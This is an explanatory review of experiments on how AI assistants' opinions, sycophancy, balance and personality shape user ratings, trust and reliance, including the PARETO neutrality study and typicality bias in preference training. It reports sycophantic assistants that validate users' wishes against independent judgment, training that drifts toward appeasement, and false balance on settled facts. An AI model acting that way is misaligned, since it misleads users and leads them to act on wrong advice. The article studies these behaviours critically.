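# How opinions, sycophancy and personality in AI assistants affect which ones people choose and trust

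## What is meant by preference, choice, trust and reliance

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are conversational programs that run on large language models, which have learned from huge amounts of text to produce fitting replies to what users type. People use them for work and study, and increasingly for personal advice. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which nearly a third of US teenagers reported having "serious conversations" with an AI instead of a person, and nearly half of American adults under 30 had sought relationship advice from one.

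AI assistants differ in whether they take a side or lay out both, how readily they agree with users, and how chatty they are. Psychologists and computer scientists run experiments to find out which of these differences make people like an assistant, use it again, believe it or follow its recommendations. A person can easily do one of these without the others, and much of the confusion about what users "prefer" comes from measuring one and reporting it as another.

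### One question, four assistants

Suppose a user, Dana, wants to quit her job immediately. She has two months of savings and no other offer, and she asks whether she should quit. Four assistants with the same knowledge give her answers of about the same length.

- The balanced assistant lists the main reasons for resigning and the main reasons for waiting, and recommends neither.
- The independent assistant recommends waiting for another offer, because two months of savings is thin. Anyone in Dana's position would get the same advice.
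- The sycophantic assistant recommends resigning. Its advice follows her wishes: had Dana wanted to stay, it would have recommended staying.
- The warm assistant gives the independent assistant's advice, for the same reasons, in a friendly and talkative manner.

A *stated opinion* is a position on a contested question that an assistant presents as correct or as its own. Of the four assistants here, only the balanced one has no stated opinion. A *balanced answer* presents the main opposing sides and endorses none, while a *one-sided answer* argues for a single side.

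*Opinion match* means that the assistant's stated opinion agrees with the user's, whatever the reason. It depends on the user as well as the answer. The independent assistant's advice conflicts with Dana's opinion, but it would match that of a colleague with the same finances who would rather stay. *Sycophancy* is narrower. It means agreeing with, validating or flattering users because it pleases them, where independent judgment would not support it. The colleague would therefore get a match without sycophancy, while Dana gets a sycophantic match from the sycophantic assistant. An experimenter who knows only that the user and assistant agree can't tell the two cases apart.

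*Stance adaptation* is changing a stated position to fit the user's. For example, an assistant might recommend waiting, then recommend resigning after Dana objects. *Social sycophancy* is affirming the user's actions, perspective or self-image, not only their factual claims.

Answers also differ in how common they are. If most assistants would tell Dana to find another job first, that is the *typical* or *consensus* answer. Advice to ask her employer for three months of unpaid leave would be *distinctive*, whether or not Dana likes it, because it departs from the typical answer.

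Finally, *perceived personality* means the traits that users attribute to an assistant. If Dana finds an assistant cold, its perceived personality for her is cold, even if the company instructed it to be outgoing and it describes itself as outgoing in a questionnaire.

### Five things a study can measure

The simplest measure is a rating of one answer. Cheng and colleagues, for example, asked participants to rate the quality of a response from 1 to 7. Ratings are easy to collect and can show small differences. But Dana might give the sycophantic assistant a 6 without seeing what the independent one would have told her. She also rates the answer before experiencing its consequences.

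In a choice between assistants, the participant sees two or more and picks one. This is closest to the ordinary meaning of "prefer", but studies offer such a choice less often than their use of the word suggests. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026) reports that participants "consistently preferred to interact with models that shared their opinions", yet each of its 1,000 participants talked to only one assistant. The study found that people rated their assistant more highly when it agreed with them, not that they chose it over another. A choice alone also doesn't show whether the participant preferred the chosen assistant by a wide margin or a narrow one.

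Intention to return is a user's own prediction of whether they will use an assistant again. Cheng and colleagues asked participants how likely they would be to use the model again for similar questions. This is a reasonable proxy for loyalty, but people don't always predict their own habits well, and a one-off study doesn't measure whether they came back.

#### Trust

Trust is harder to define because it is an attitude. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) gives the dominant definition, by Lee and See, as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and they are vulnerable. Dana's situation is uncertain because she can't know how long a job search will take, and she is vulnerable because she is the one who will have to pay the rent.

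In *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)*, Malle and Ullman (2023) explain how they built a measure that divides this attitude into separate dimensions. They had expected two kinds of trust, but people grouped trust-related words in ways that suggested more. In the study behind the current version, 92 people sorted 41 terms into as many groups as they liked, from two to six, and the results fitted five dimensions. Reliability and competence make up *performance trust*, the belief that the assistant is capable and reliable. Ethics, transparency and benevolence make up *moral trust*, the belief that it is honest and has integrity.

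Each dimension has four short items. *Tactile interaction with social robots influences attitudes and behaviour* (2024) lists all 20. The competence items are competent, skilled, capable and meticulous. Respondents can tick "Does Not Fit" if they think a quality such as kindness doesn't apply to software. Cheng and colleagues used a ten-item form, scored from 0 to 7, with four items for performance trust and six for moral trust.

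The HRI Scale Database's *Multdimensional Measure of Trust* (2024), an entry in a catalogue of human–robot interaction scales, credits the paper with only 3 of the 13 things a good account of a scale should contain, largely because the details are in Ullman's dissertation. That score is a little harsh. For example, the entry marks reliability as unreported, although Malle and Ullman report a high range for internal consistency (how closely the items of a scale move together). They acknowledge a more serious weakness, which is that scores on the five dimensions tend to rise and fall together, and statistical analysis usually finds two factors in people's answers, not five. However, when Ullman gave people information about an agent's kindness, their benevolence scores changed more than their other scores. It seems safe to use the split between performance and moral trust, but any finer distinction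 should be treated with caution.

The Short Trust in Automation Scale is much quicker to complete. McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, cut an older 12-item questionnaire to three items so that researchers could measure trust repeatedly without interrupting the task. In Eder and colleagues' wording, the items are "I am confident in the chatbot", "The chatbot is reliable" and "I can trust the chatbot". The short scale leaves out the older questionnaire's items on integrity and deception, so it doesn't separate honesty from skill. If Dana thinks an assistant is clever and also a flatterer, the Multi-Dimensional Measure can show both beliefs, but the short scale combines them into a single number.

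Neither scale measures whether the assistant deserves the trust. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of ways to measure competent AI use, says that a trust score alone, high or low, cannot establish good judgment.

#### Reliance

*Reliance* is the behaviour of acting on an assistant's advice or adopting its answer. Researchers usually measure it by having people answer a question, hear the advice, and answer again. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used this method with conversations and counted how often participants ended up with the assistant's answer.

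Where the answer is a number, researchers can measure partial reliance with the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (B − A) / (R − A)

Here A is the person's first answer, R is the recommendation and B is the final answer. If Dana thinks two months of savings is enough, the assistant recommends six, and she settles on three, the weight is (3 − 2) / (6 − 2) = 0.25. The weight is 0 if she ignores the advice and 1 if she adopts it fully. Love and colleagues report that studies typically find an average of about 0.3, but they warn, citing earlier work, that a person who ignores the advice 70% of the time and adopts it fully the other 30% also averages 0.3 without ever compromising.

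Simpler counts can mislead too. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments and describes two common counts. The agreement fraction is the share of decisions that match the advice. By this measure, Dana's resignation would count as reliance on the sycophantic assistant, although she meant to resign anyway. The switch fraction is the share of first decisions that people change after seeing the advice. It avoids that mistake but doesn't measure whether the changes were for the better.

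Reliance also doesn't show what someone thinks of an assistant. Dana may follow an assistant because she believes it, or because she has nobody else to ask at midnight. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), a study based on interviews and think-aloud sessions, students trusted human experts more than AI but relied more on AI. They rated the experts' knowledge higher, but social barriers kept them from asking the experts.

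### How the experiments work

To test different versions of an assistant, researchers usually take an existing model and change its *system prompt*, the hidden instructions it receives before the user's first message. Eder and colleagues used one to tell a version of GPT-5 which topic to discuss, which side to argue, and whether to behave like an extrovert or an introvert. Another model then classified 50 simulated conversations, correctly identifying the personality in 47 and the side argued in all 50. In a 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

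This method offers control because the underlying model stays the same, but the results depend on which two conditions are compared. Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval and included no neutral version, so a gap in ratings could come from people liking approval, resenting criticism, or both.

In a *between-subjects* design, each participant uses one version, chosen at random, and the researcher compares group averages. To answer Dana's question this way, a researcher could recruit 400 people in her position and give each assistant to 100 of them. Eder and colleagues combined each of two opinions with each of two personalities, making four versions, which is called a 2×2 design. In a *within-subjects* design, each participant uses several versions, so they can compare them and choose. This takes fewer participants, because the researcher can compare each person's responses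 across versions. But the order of the versions may affect the results, and participants may guess what the study is about.

Most of the results are averages on a 7-point scale, where 1 usually means "strongly disagree" or "not at all", 4 is the middle and 7 is the opposite extreme. Some studies use a 5-point scale. Averaging assumes that the step from 3 to 4 is as big as the step from 6 to 7, which may not be true, but Cheng and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they reran their analysis without that assumption. If the average rises from 4.0 to 4.4, a paper may report a 10% increase, but this describes the average score and doesn't mean that 10% more people responded favorably.

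To compare results across scales, researchers use *Cohen's d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual scores around their average). McGrath and colleagues had people read about a virtual assistant that had recommended either a good phone plan or a bad one. Average trust was 5.03 after the good plan and 3.38 after the bad one, with a standard deviation of about 0.86 in each group, so d = (5.03 − 3.38) / 0.86, or about 1.9, which is very large. If scores follow a bell curve, a random person from the higher group would outscore a random person from the lower group about 91% of the time. At d = 0.2, which Eder and colleagues treat as a small effect, the figure is 56%, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ. Small effects take large samples to detect. Eder and colleagues calculated that they needed about 900 people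 to have an 80% chance of finding one that size.

### How preference data train a model

Companies also collect ratings and choices to rank and train their models. These records of which answers people rated higher are called *preference data*. In the standard method, a person sees two answers to the same request and marks the better one. Engineers use many such judgements to train a second model, the reward model, which gives every answer a score. It is trained so that the gap between two scores predicts which answer people will pick. If the scores are a and b, the predicted chance of picking the first answer is 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. Further training then shifts the assistant towards answers with high scores. The procedure takes no account of why people liked an answer. If raters in Dana's mood mark "resign" as the better advice,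 the reward model will score it higher. Cheng and colleagues think that optimising for user satisfaction has probably already pushed models towards appeasement.

### Winning on ratings, losing on calibration

*Calibrated trust* is trust that rises and falls with the assistant's accuracy. Raees and Papangelis call the matching behaviour appropriate reliance: following correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. Following incorrect advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance. Researchers need to know the right answers to measure any of these, so Jones and colleagues used questions about science, logic and probability. Dana's question has no known right answer. Jones and colleagues list career advice among the cases where feedback comes late, and by then it may be hard to tell whether the assistant was at fault.

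In a hypothetical experiment with invented numbers, Dana and 199 other people are given job questions that have correct answers, about notice periods, taxes and benefits. Half of them consult the sycophantic assistant and half the independent one. Each assistant is right 60% of the time. After every answer, users rate it, report their trust, and decide whether to act on it.

| | Sycophantic assistant | Independent assistant |
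|---|---|---|
| Average rating of answers (1–7) | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| Average trust (1–7) | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Trust when the answer was right | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| Trust when the answer was wrong | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| Right answers that users acted on | 70% | 90% |
| Wrong answers that users acted on | 70% | 40% |

The sycophantic assistant gets higher ratings, but average trust is 5.0 for both assistants (60% of 6.0 plus 40% of 3.5), and users follow each one on 70 of every 100 answers. The difference in reliance appears only when right and wrong answers are counted separately. Out of every 100 answers, users of the sycophantic assistant act on 28 wrong ones and ignore 18 right ones, compared with 16 and 6 for the independent assistant. The sycophantic assistant's agreement sounds the same whether it is right or wrong, so its users can't tell which answers to follow. The independent assistant gives reasons, and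 some users notice when those reasons are weak.

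## One-sided and balanced answers to contested questions

When a user asks whether the United States should abolish the death penalty, an assistant can respond in four ways. It can take a side, as the Chinese company Alibaba's model did when it argued for abolition on the ground that human life is always valuable. It can present both sides, as a Google model did when it gave strong arguments for each and noted that the states remain divided. Harrison (2025) describes both answers in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*. The assistant can also hedge by stating a position with less confidence, for example that abolition is probably the better policy although the evidence on deterrence is mixed. Or it can refuse to discuss the subject.

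People tend to call any answer that doesn't take a side "neutral", whether it is hedged, balanced or a refusal. A hedged answer still states an opinion, while a refusal gives the user no information about the issue. A balanced answer presents each side's case, and can do so at full strength without hedging. Most of the experiments compare one-sided answers with balanced ones. In the largest experiment, people approved most highly of answers that took their own side, but they approved of balanced answers nearly as much, and far more than of answers that took the other side.

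### The PARETO study

Stray, Yang and colleagues ran that experiment in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) and released its data as PARETO. They picked 20 issues that divide Americans, such as abortion, gun control and the minimum wage, and collected 10 questions about each, nearly all from Reddit posts. Some questions are neutral ("Should Abortion be legal?") and others are openly hostile to one side. They generated eight answers to each question, 1,600 in all, most of them around 150 words long.

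Five of the eight answers were defaults, which GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick wrote without instructions about stance. GPT-5.4 also wrote one answer for each side and one balanced answer. For the one-sided answers, the researchers told it to state the arguments as facts and leave out disclaimers. For the balanced answer, they gave it both one-sided answers and told it to shorten each to a paragraph of the same length, then add a brief opening and a closing paragraph on trade-offs. Each side came first in half of the balanced answers. Because one model wrote all three from the same arguments, differences in approval between them should come mainly from stance rather than writing quality.

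The 7,434 participants all lived in the United States. Each gave their own position on four issues, read one answer on each, and rated how much they agreed with seven statements, such as "I approve of this AI response", for a total of 208,152 ratings. The researchers converted these to scores from 0 ("strongly disagree") to 1 ("strongly agree"), with 0.5 for neutral and 0.75 for "agree". A score of 0.70 therefore means that the average reader came close to agreeing, not that 70% of readers approved.

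To average over issues, the researchers labelled one side of each issue as more conservative and the other as more liberal.

| Answer | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the conservative side (GPT) | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Takes the liberal side (GPT) | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Balanced (GPT) | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Claude default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
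| GPT default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Llama default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok default | 0.60 | 0.61 |

People rated an answer that took their side at about 0.75 and one that took the other side at about 0.48, which is almost exactly neutral. Both sides rated the balanced answer only 0.06 lower than the answer that argued their own case.

Four of the five default answers got higher approval from liberals than from conservatives, and GPT's had the widest gap. Liberals liked GPT's default answer slightly more than its balanced one (0.72 against 0.69), while conservatives preferred the balanced answer to every default. But the lean varied by issue, and most default answers got higher approval from the conservative side on school vouchers and on whether the First Amendment should protect hate speech. Approval also fell, especially for default answers, when the question was politically or emotionally charged,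 which matters because real users don't word their questions as neutrally as pollsters do.

### Maximum equal approval

Stray and colleagues use these scores to define political neutrality. In their view, neutrality is meant to keep the trust of people who disagree with each other, as a mediator has to. A neutral answer should therefore win as much approval as possible from both sides, in equal measure.

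Let s₁(x, y) and s₂(x, y) be the approval that answer y to question x gets from each side. An answer is on the *Pareto frontier*, P(x), if no other answer does better with one side without doing worse with the other. The *maximum equal approval* answer is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap between the sides:

y* = arg min over y in P(x) of |s₁(x, y) − s₂(x, y)|

The averages in the table show why the definition needs both the frontier and the gap. Grok's default answer has a gap of 0.01, the same as the balanced answer, but both sides approved of the balanced answer more, so Grok's is not on the frontier and doesn't count as neutral. The conservative answer is on the frontier because conservatives approved of it more than any other answer, but its gap is 0.26.

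The researchers applied the definition to each issue separately. The balanced answer was on the frontier for 17 of the 20 issues and was the maximum equal approval answer for 12 of them. The default answers of GPT and Gemini came next, with three issues each. This comparison only identifies the best of the eight answers they tested, and a better-written balanced answer might beat all of them.

One objection to the definition is that it gives the two sides equal weight even when one is larger. If 90% of people hold one view, the other 10% get just as much say. Stray and colleagues regard this as a protection for minorities, and they accept that some cases may call for different weights. They think a society needs some widely used assistants that both sides trust, but not that every assistant should be neutral.

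### When taking a side pays

Suppose an assistant doesn't know what the user thinks and has to choose between a one-sided answer and a balanced one. Stray and colleagues do not make this calculation, but anyone can make it from their averages. If the user is on the conservative side, a one-sided answer gets 0.74 when it matches the user's view and 0.47 when it doesn't, while the balanced answer gets 0.68. With p as the chance of a match, the one-sided answer does better on average only if

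0.74p + 0.47(1 − p) > 0.68

This gives p > 0.21 / 0.27, or about 78%. For a user on the liberal side, the three scores are 0.75, 0.48 and 0.69, and the threshold is the same.

The threshold is high because a right guess gains 0.06 and a wrong guess loses 0.21. An assistant that picked sides at random would average about 0.61, well below the balanced answer's score. However, the threshold is sensitive to small changes in the scores. It would have been about 74% if the balanced answer had scored 0.01 lower.

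Knowing a user's general politics may not be enough for an assistant to guess their side correctly 78% of the time. Most participants took the conservative side on some of their four issues and the liberal side on others. Someone who takes the conservative side on three of the four would agree with a consistently conservative assistant 75% of the time, just short of the threshold. The wording of the question is often a better clue. For example, it is easy to guess the views of someone who asks "Why isn't affirmative action racist?", one of the questions in the study. An assistant that used such clues could probably pass the threshold on many questions, but it would be fitting its stance to the user, and on these averages it would gain at most 0.06.

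On a few issues, balanced answers lowered approval much more. Approval fell by 26% among conservatives on abortion and by 14% among liberals on moving police funds to social services when the answer went from their own side to balanced. These balanced answers had the same format as the rest, with a paragraph for each side. Stray and colleagues attribute the drop to disapproval of including the other side at all. A person who thinks that abortion is killing may not think a decent answer would include the case for it. For such users, the threshold at which a one-sided answer gains more approval would probably be well under 78%. Even so, each of the 20 issues had at least one answer that scored above 0.60 with both sides.

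### Trust and future use

Two of the seven statements were about the assistant rather than the answer: that the participant could trust it, and that they would someday ask it a question themselves. Participants agreed with these less than with the statements about the answer, but the pattern was the same. One-sided answers did best among participants whose side they took, and balanced answers averaged above 0.60 on both sides. Trust and intended use also correlated closely with approval, and Stray and colleagues conclude from this that a neutral assistant could be commercially viable.

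That conclusion goes further than the data. The survey asked people to imagine that an AI had written a reply to somebody else's question, and to rate their trust in the AI after reading only that reply. They rated the reply on the same screen, so a good impression of one could easily carry over to the other. More importantly, each participant read only one answer per issue, so nobody chose between two answers, let alone between products. Stray and colleagues use the drop in approval from one-sided to balanced answers to measure how tempting it would be to switch to an assistant that agrees with the user. The drop may be a reasonable guide, but a small difference in ratings can still determine which assistant people choose if most of them lean the same way.

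People found answers that took their own side and left out the opposing case about as fair as balanced answers. On average, their agreement with the statement "This AI response is fair" was lower by 2% or less when they read a balanced answer. So when people call an answer fair, they may partly mean that they agree with it.

### False balance and evasion in the complaints

Participants also wrote comments, which a language model sorted by the reasons they gave. The researchers looked at the comments of people who strongly disliked an answer, defined as an average score of 0.25 or lower over the seven statements. Participants strongly disliked 14% of one-sided answers, 7% of default answers and 4% of balanced ones.

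Among people who disliked a balanced answer, 10% complained of false balance, compared with 6% for disliked default answers. On school vouchers, one participant wrote that there "are not two sides of this coin". Complaints that suggest evasion were more common. Of those who disliked a balanced answer, 18% thought it misread or failed to address the question, 18% found it generic, and 20% found it confusing. Yet 45% called it one-sided. Some of them may have been showing the *hostile media effect*, the tendency of people with strong views to see even-handed coverage as biased against them.

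Only 4% of balanced answers got such low scores, so roughly one balanced answer in 250 drew a complaint about false balance. More people than that were probably bothered by it, because this count leaves out anyone who disliked the balance but gave a middling score.

Some people evidently want an assistant to take a position, which a balanced answer can't do. In the favourable comments, 66% of people who liked a balanced answer praised its balance, and 9% praised it for taking a reasoned stance. Of those who liked a one-sided answer, 14% praised its balance and 26% its reasoned stance. One participant liked Grok's default answer on gun control because it gave its position at once and didn't sugar-coat it.

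None of the eight answers was designed as a refusal, so PARETO has no approval score for refusing. The closest evidence is that 16% of people who liked a default answer praised it for engaging with a controversial topic instead of avoiding it. As Stray and colleagues point out, a refusal may have no slant and still get little approval.

### Perceived slant

The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked people which way an answer leaned, rather than whether they approved of it. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), they collected 180,126 judgements from 10,007 Americans on the answers of 24 models to questions on 30 political topics. Harrison reports that people saw nearly all the models as leaning left on 18 of the questions. Republicans saw a stronger lean, but Democrats also saw one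 in models from seven of the eight companies.

The researchers then instructed models to be neutral. The new answers used more words such as "complex" and "balance", and people found them less biased and better in quality. Harrison adds that users were more likely to trust these answers and to consider using the model, but the researchers report a modest gain in intended use among Republicans. This fits PARETO well, since Republicans had the most to gain from correcting a leftward lean.

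PARETO distinguishes balance from hesitancy, but the instruction made the answers both more balanced and more hesitant, so the experiment can't separate the appeal of hearing both sides from the appeal of a cautious tone.

Hall's essay *AI's Political Architecture* reports a stronger result from a later round of the study. Democrats, Republicans and Independents all rated answers classed as unslanted in the evaluations higher in quality than slanted ones, even when the slant was towards their own party. Hall concludes that Americans generally don't want an assistant that echoes their politics.

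This seems to contradict PARETO, in which people liked answers for their own side best. The difference may be due to who decided which answers were slanted. Stray and colleagues wrote the answers to take a given side, so they knew which were one-sided, while Hall and his co-authors relied on readers' perceptions. Readers may be slow to notice a slant they agree with, as the fairness ratings in PARETO suggest. If so, some answers that took their side will have ended up in Hall's unslanted group and raised its ratings. PARETO is the better evidence on the narrower question of whether people approve of an answer that takes their side.

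Hall also cautions in Harrison's article that neutral answers could reinforce the status quo, which is itself a slant. He says some matters of fact or principle may need to take priority over seeming unslanted.

### Balanced assistants in conversation

Most people talk with an assistant rather than read a finished paragraph from one in a survey. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 83 people talk with a GPT-3.5 chatbot about whether economic growth helps environmental protection. The balanced chatbot answered each of the user's arguments with one point in favour and one against, the reinforcing chatbot always agreed, and the opposing chatbot always disagreed.

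People trusted the balanced and reinforcing chatbots more than the opposing one. Balance didn't visibly reduce trust in this small study, which is consistent with PARETO. But more people changed their stated position after talking to the opposing chatbot (16 of 27, or 59%) than after talking to the balanced one (9 of 29, or 31%) or the reinforcing one (9 of 27, or 33%). Only the difference between opposing and balanced was statistically significant. Users often described the opposing chatbot as strong in reasoning and the reinforcing one as friendly.

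So the chatbot that people trusted least may also have made them think the most. The opposing chatbot is unusual, though, because it had no fixed position and argued against whichever view the user held. People might trust an assistant more if it disagreed with them only some of the time.

### Infobot and conspiracy believers

An audience that distrusts mainstream sources is a harder test for balanced answers. For *Investigating perceived trust and utility of balanced news chatbots*, Dubey, Ketelaar and colleagues (2026) built a chatbot called Infobot that offered eight news articles about climate change. Four gave the mainstream view and four rejected it, two by alleging a secret plot and two by attacking climate "alarmism". Participants picked at least four headlines, read short summaries, and rated the chatbot from 1 to 7. Infobot is much simpler than ChatGPT because it offered a fixed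 menu and didn't compose arguments.

People with strong conspiracy beliefs trusted Infobot more than people with weak ones did, the opposite of what the researchers expected. In the first study, the 84 people with strong beliefs gave it an average trust rating of 5.48, and the 93 with weak beliefs gave it 4.39. Their average ratings for intention to use such a chatbot were 5.86 and 4.05.

However, the believers in the first study were no more likely than the others to doubt that humans cause global warming, so the mainstream articles may not have contradicted their views. The second study recruited people who believed specifically in conspiracies about climate change. Trust was again higher among believers (5.54, 23 people) than among non-believers (4.54, 35 people).

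Dubey and colleagues conclude that balanced chatbots are a promising way to reach people in closed information bubbles, but there are reasons to doubt this. Everyone used the same balanced chatbot, so the studies can't show that people liked it for its balance. Believers might have rated a one-sided chatbot just as highly, or might have liked chatbots more in general. The instructions also told participants beforehand that news chatbots present a balanced selection from many sources. And people may trust a source that carries both sides without reading both. In the first study, believers spent less time than non-believers on three of the four mainstream articles, averaging about 13 seconds on one of them, compared with 30 for non-believers.

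### When the facts are settled

Infobot also has a more basic problem, *false balance*, which means presenting opposing views as equally credible when the evidence clearly favours one. It gave half the space to opponents of the well-established finding that humans are warming the climate. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026), a catalogue of types of bias in journalism, traces false balance to the well-meant practice of letting the audience decide. This practice makes sense for opinions and interpretations, where there may be no correct answer, but it misleads when the facts are checkable and one side is wrong. Citing earlier research, the catalogue adds that a false claim can sway readers even when a fact-check comes with it.

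This makes the gap in trust between the two groups of Infobot users look less encouraging. Dubey and colleagues suggest that some non-believers may have been defending their own bubble. But someone who knows the evidence on climate change has a good reason to trust a news source less when half of its headlines dispute it. The non-believers' lower trust may have been better calibrated than the believers' enthusiasm.

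Assistants can make the same mistake. Hall recounts that in February 2024 someone asked Google's Gemini whether Elon Musk's tweets or Hitler had done more harm to society, and it left the answer up to each individual. Hall thinks models should lay out the main perspectives when the evidence is mixed or the question depends on values, and give the answer when the evidence is overwhelming.

PARETO covers questions of value, which gives Stray and colleagues a straightforward reply to the objection. They asked whether people favour carbon taxes, not whether the climate is changing, and no experiment could show that one side of the carbon tax question is simply mistaken. This reply works as a defence of the study, but it also means we can learn little from PARETO about settled facts, where a high score for a two-sided answer would be a bad result.

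The reply is weaker as a defence of balanced answers in general, because questions of value usually involve factual claims. Whether to raise the minimum wage depends partly on how many jobs would be lost. The one-sided answers presented such claims as facts, the balanced answers condensed them, and none of the seven statements was about whether the claims were true. Stray and colleagues accept that an answer people approve of isn't necessarily true. They expect each side to penalise the other's misleading arguments, which would make the best-scoring answers more accurate, but they leave testing this to future work.

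Deciding which views belong in a balanced answer is harder still. Stray and colleagues suggest including a position when enough people hold it, whether or not it is plausible in the abstract. If an answer has room for five positions, any like-minded group that makes up a fifth of the population would be entitled to have its view included. That seems fair for disputes about values, but on questions of fact it would let in any sufficiently popular error. Stray and colleagues would exclude some extreme cases, such as incitement to violence, but they think that suppressing a widely held view usually does more harm than airing it.

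*Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (Cheon, 2026) tested whether assistants adopt false balance on their own when a user doubts the science. It used three small open models and 135,000 answers about climate change, vaccines and evolution, and counted the wording of assertion, hedging and false balance separately. None of the models moved towards false balance when the user was strongly sceptical. On climate change, a Llama model used almost three times as much language asserting the consensus as it did with a neutral user, a Qwen model softened its tone but kept its position, and a Mistral model barely changed. The vaccine results were more worrying because the Llama model's rebuttals of myths became weaker when the user was sceptical, although the Qwen model held about as firm on the facts as it had on climate.

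## Unusual answers and typical ones

An answer can take a side and still be ordinary, like the advice that Dana should find another job first. So whether people like unusual answers is a separate question from whether they like one-sided ones. It is also separate from whether they like answers that agree with them, although those two questions are easy to confuse.

Dana, who wants to resign, and her colleague, who would rather stay, illustrate the four combinations.

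| | Agrees with the user | Disagrees with the user |
|---|---|---|
| Typical answer | The colleague hears "find another job first" | Dana hears "find another job first" |
| Distinctive answer | Dana hears "resign today" | Dana hears "ask for three months of unpaid leave" |

If Dana gives "resign today" a high rating, she may like unconventional advice, or she may just like hearing that she is right. Ratings of typical answers have the same problem. Many answers are typical because many people hold that view, so they match more users' opinions than unusual answers do, and a high average rating could reflect only that match. Eder and colleagues varied whether the assistant agreed with the user, so their experiment compares the columns of this table but provides no evidence about the rows.

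People also sometimes prefer an advisor that disagrees with them. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) had 121 people fill in a questionnaire about their values and then read three AI advisors' replies to eight everyday dilemmas. One dilemma was whether to go to a friend's birthday party or prepare for a work presentation. For a participant who valued caring for others above achievement, one advisor recommended the party because being there shows care, and another recommended it because it would strengthen the participant's reputation. A third recommended staying home because caring for a friend also means not overextending yourself. Asked which advisor they would consult, participants chose the one that argued from their values for the opposite decision 40% of the time, the one that shared both their values and their decision 31%, and the one that shared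 only their decision 29%.

A taste for the unexpected may not explain this preference. Few people would use friendship as an argument for missing a party, but going to a party to boost your reputation is an odd argument too, and the advisor that made such arguments came last. The researchers inferred each participant's decision from the questionnaire, so some participants may have agreed with the advisor that supposedly opposed them. When participants chose advisors for new tasks without seeing the replies first, the preference faded and no advisor had a reliable lead.

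### Typicality bias

The best evidence that people prefer typical answers comes from preference data. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that people who rate answers have a *typicality bias*, meaning that they systematically favour familiar text. Psychologists have long found that people like things more after repeated exposure and tend to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better.

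To measure how typical an answer is, the researchers use a *base model*, a language model that has learned to predict text but has not yet had the training that turns it into an assistant. The more probable the base model finds an answer, the more typical it is. They then model the rating r of an answer y to a question x as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

Here r_true is the answer's true quality, π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the base model gives it, and ε(x) is noise that affects all answers to the question equally. The weight α is the typicality bias. If it is positive, raters give the higher rating to the more typical of two equally good answers, and if it is zero, they consider only quality.

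Good answers may also be typical ones, so estimating α requires pairs of answers that are equally good. *Verbalized Sampling* uses HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each answer's correctness and overall helpfulness separately. It takes 6,874 pairs of answers to the same question with the same correctness rating, and tests how well the difference in log-probability predicts which answer people found more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, and both results are very unlikely to be due to chance. If an answer goes from one standard deviation less typical than the other answer to one standard deviation more typical, its chance of being rated more helpful rises by 17 to 19 percentage points, or roughly from 41% to 59%.

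That is a substantial effect, but correctness is only part of quality. One of two equally correct answers can be clearer, and clear writing is often easy to predict. Some of what the researchers count as bias may therefore be a sensible preference for clarity. Using all 28,283 pairs and adjusting for correctness gave slightly lower estimates (0.46 and 0.49), but this adjustment doesn't account for differences in clarity.

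### How training sharpens a model

A modest bias in ratings can have a large effect on a model. In the standard method, training looks for the model that gets the highest average rating, minus a penalty for drifting away from the base model. The size of the penalty is β. This problem has a known solution, in which the trained model gives each answer a probability proportional to

π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

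The next step is to substitute the biased rating for r. The typicality term becomes exp(α log π_ref / β), which is the same as π_ref raised to the power α/β. Multiplying it by the π_ref already there gives

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ × exp(r_true(x, y) / β), with γ = 1 + α/β

If α is positive, γ is greater than 1, and raising probabilities to a power greater than 1 widens the gaps between them.

For example, suppose a base model gives Dana one of three equally good pieces of advice. If α is 0.5 and β is 0.25, then γ is 3, so we cube each probability and divide the result by the sum of the cubes, 0.160.

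| Advice | Base model | Cubed | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find another job first | 50% | 0.125 | 78% |
| Resign today | 30% | 0.027 | 17% |
| Ask for unpaid leave | 20% | 0.008 | 5% |

With these numbers, raters would prefer "find another job first" to "ask for unpaid leave" only 61% of the time. Yet the trained model recommends the job search about 16 times as often as the leave, compared with 2.5 times for the base model. With a weaker penalty (β = 0.1), γ would be 6 and the model would recommend the job search 95% of the time.

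An unusual answer can still succeed if it is much better. Suppose asking for leave is such good advice that two-thirds of unbiased raters would prefer it to either alternative. Without typicality bias, the trained model would recommend it about 80% of the time. With the bias, the model would recommend it only 45% of the time, as often as the job search.

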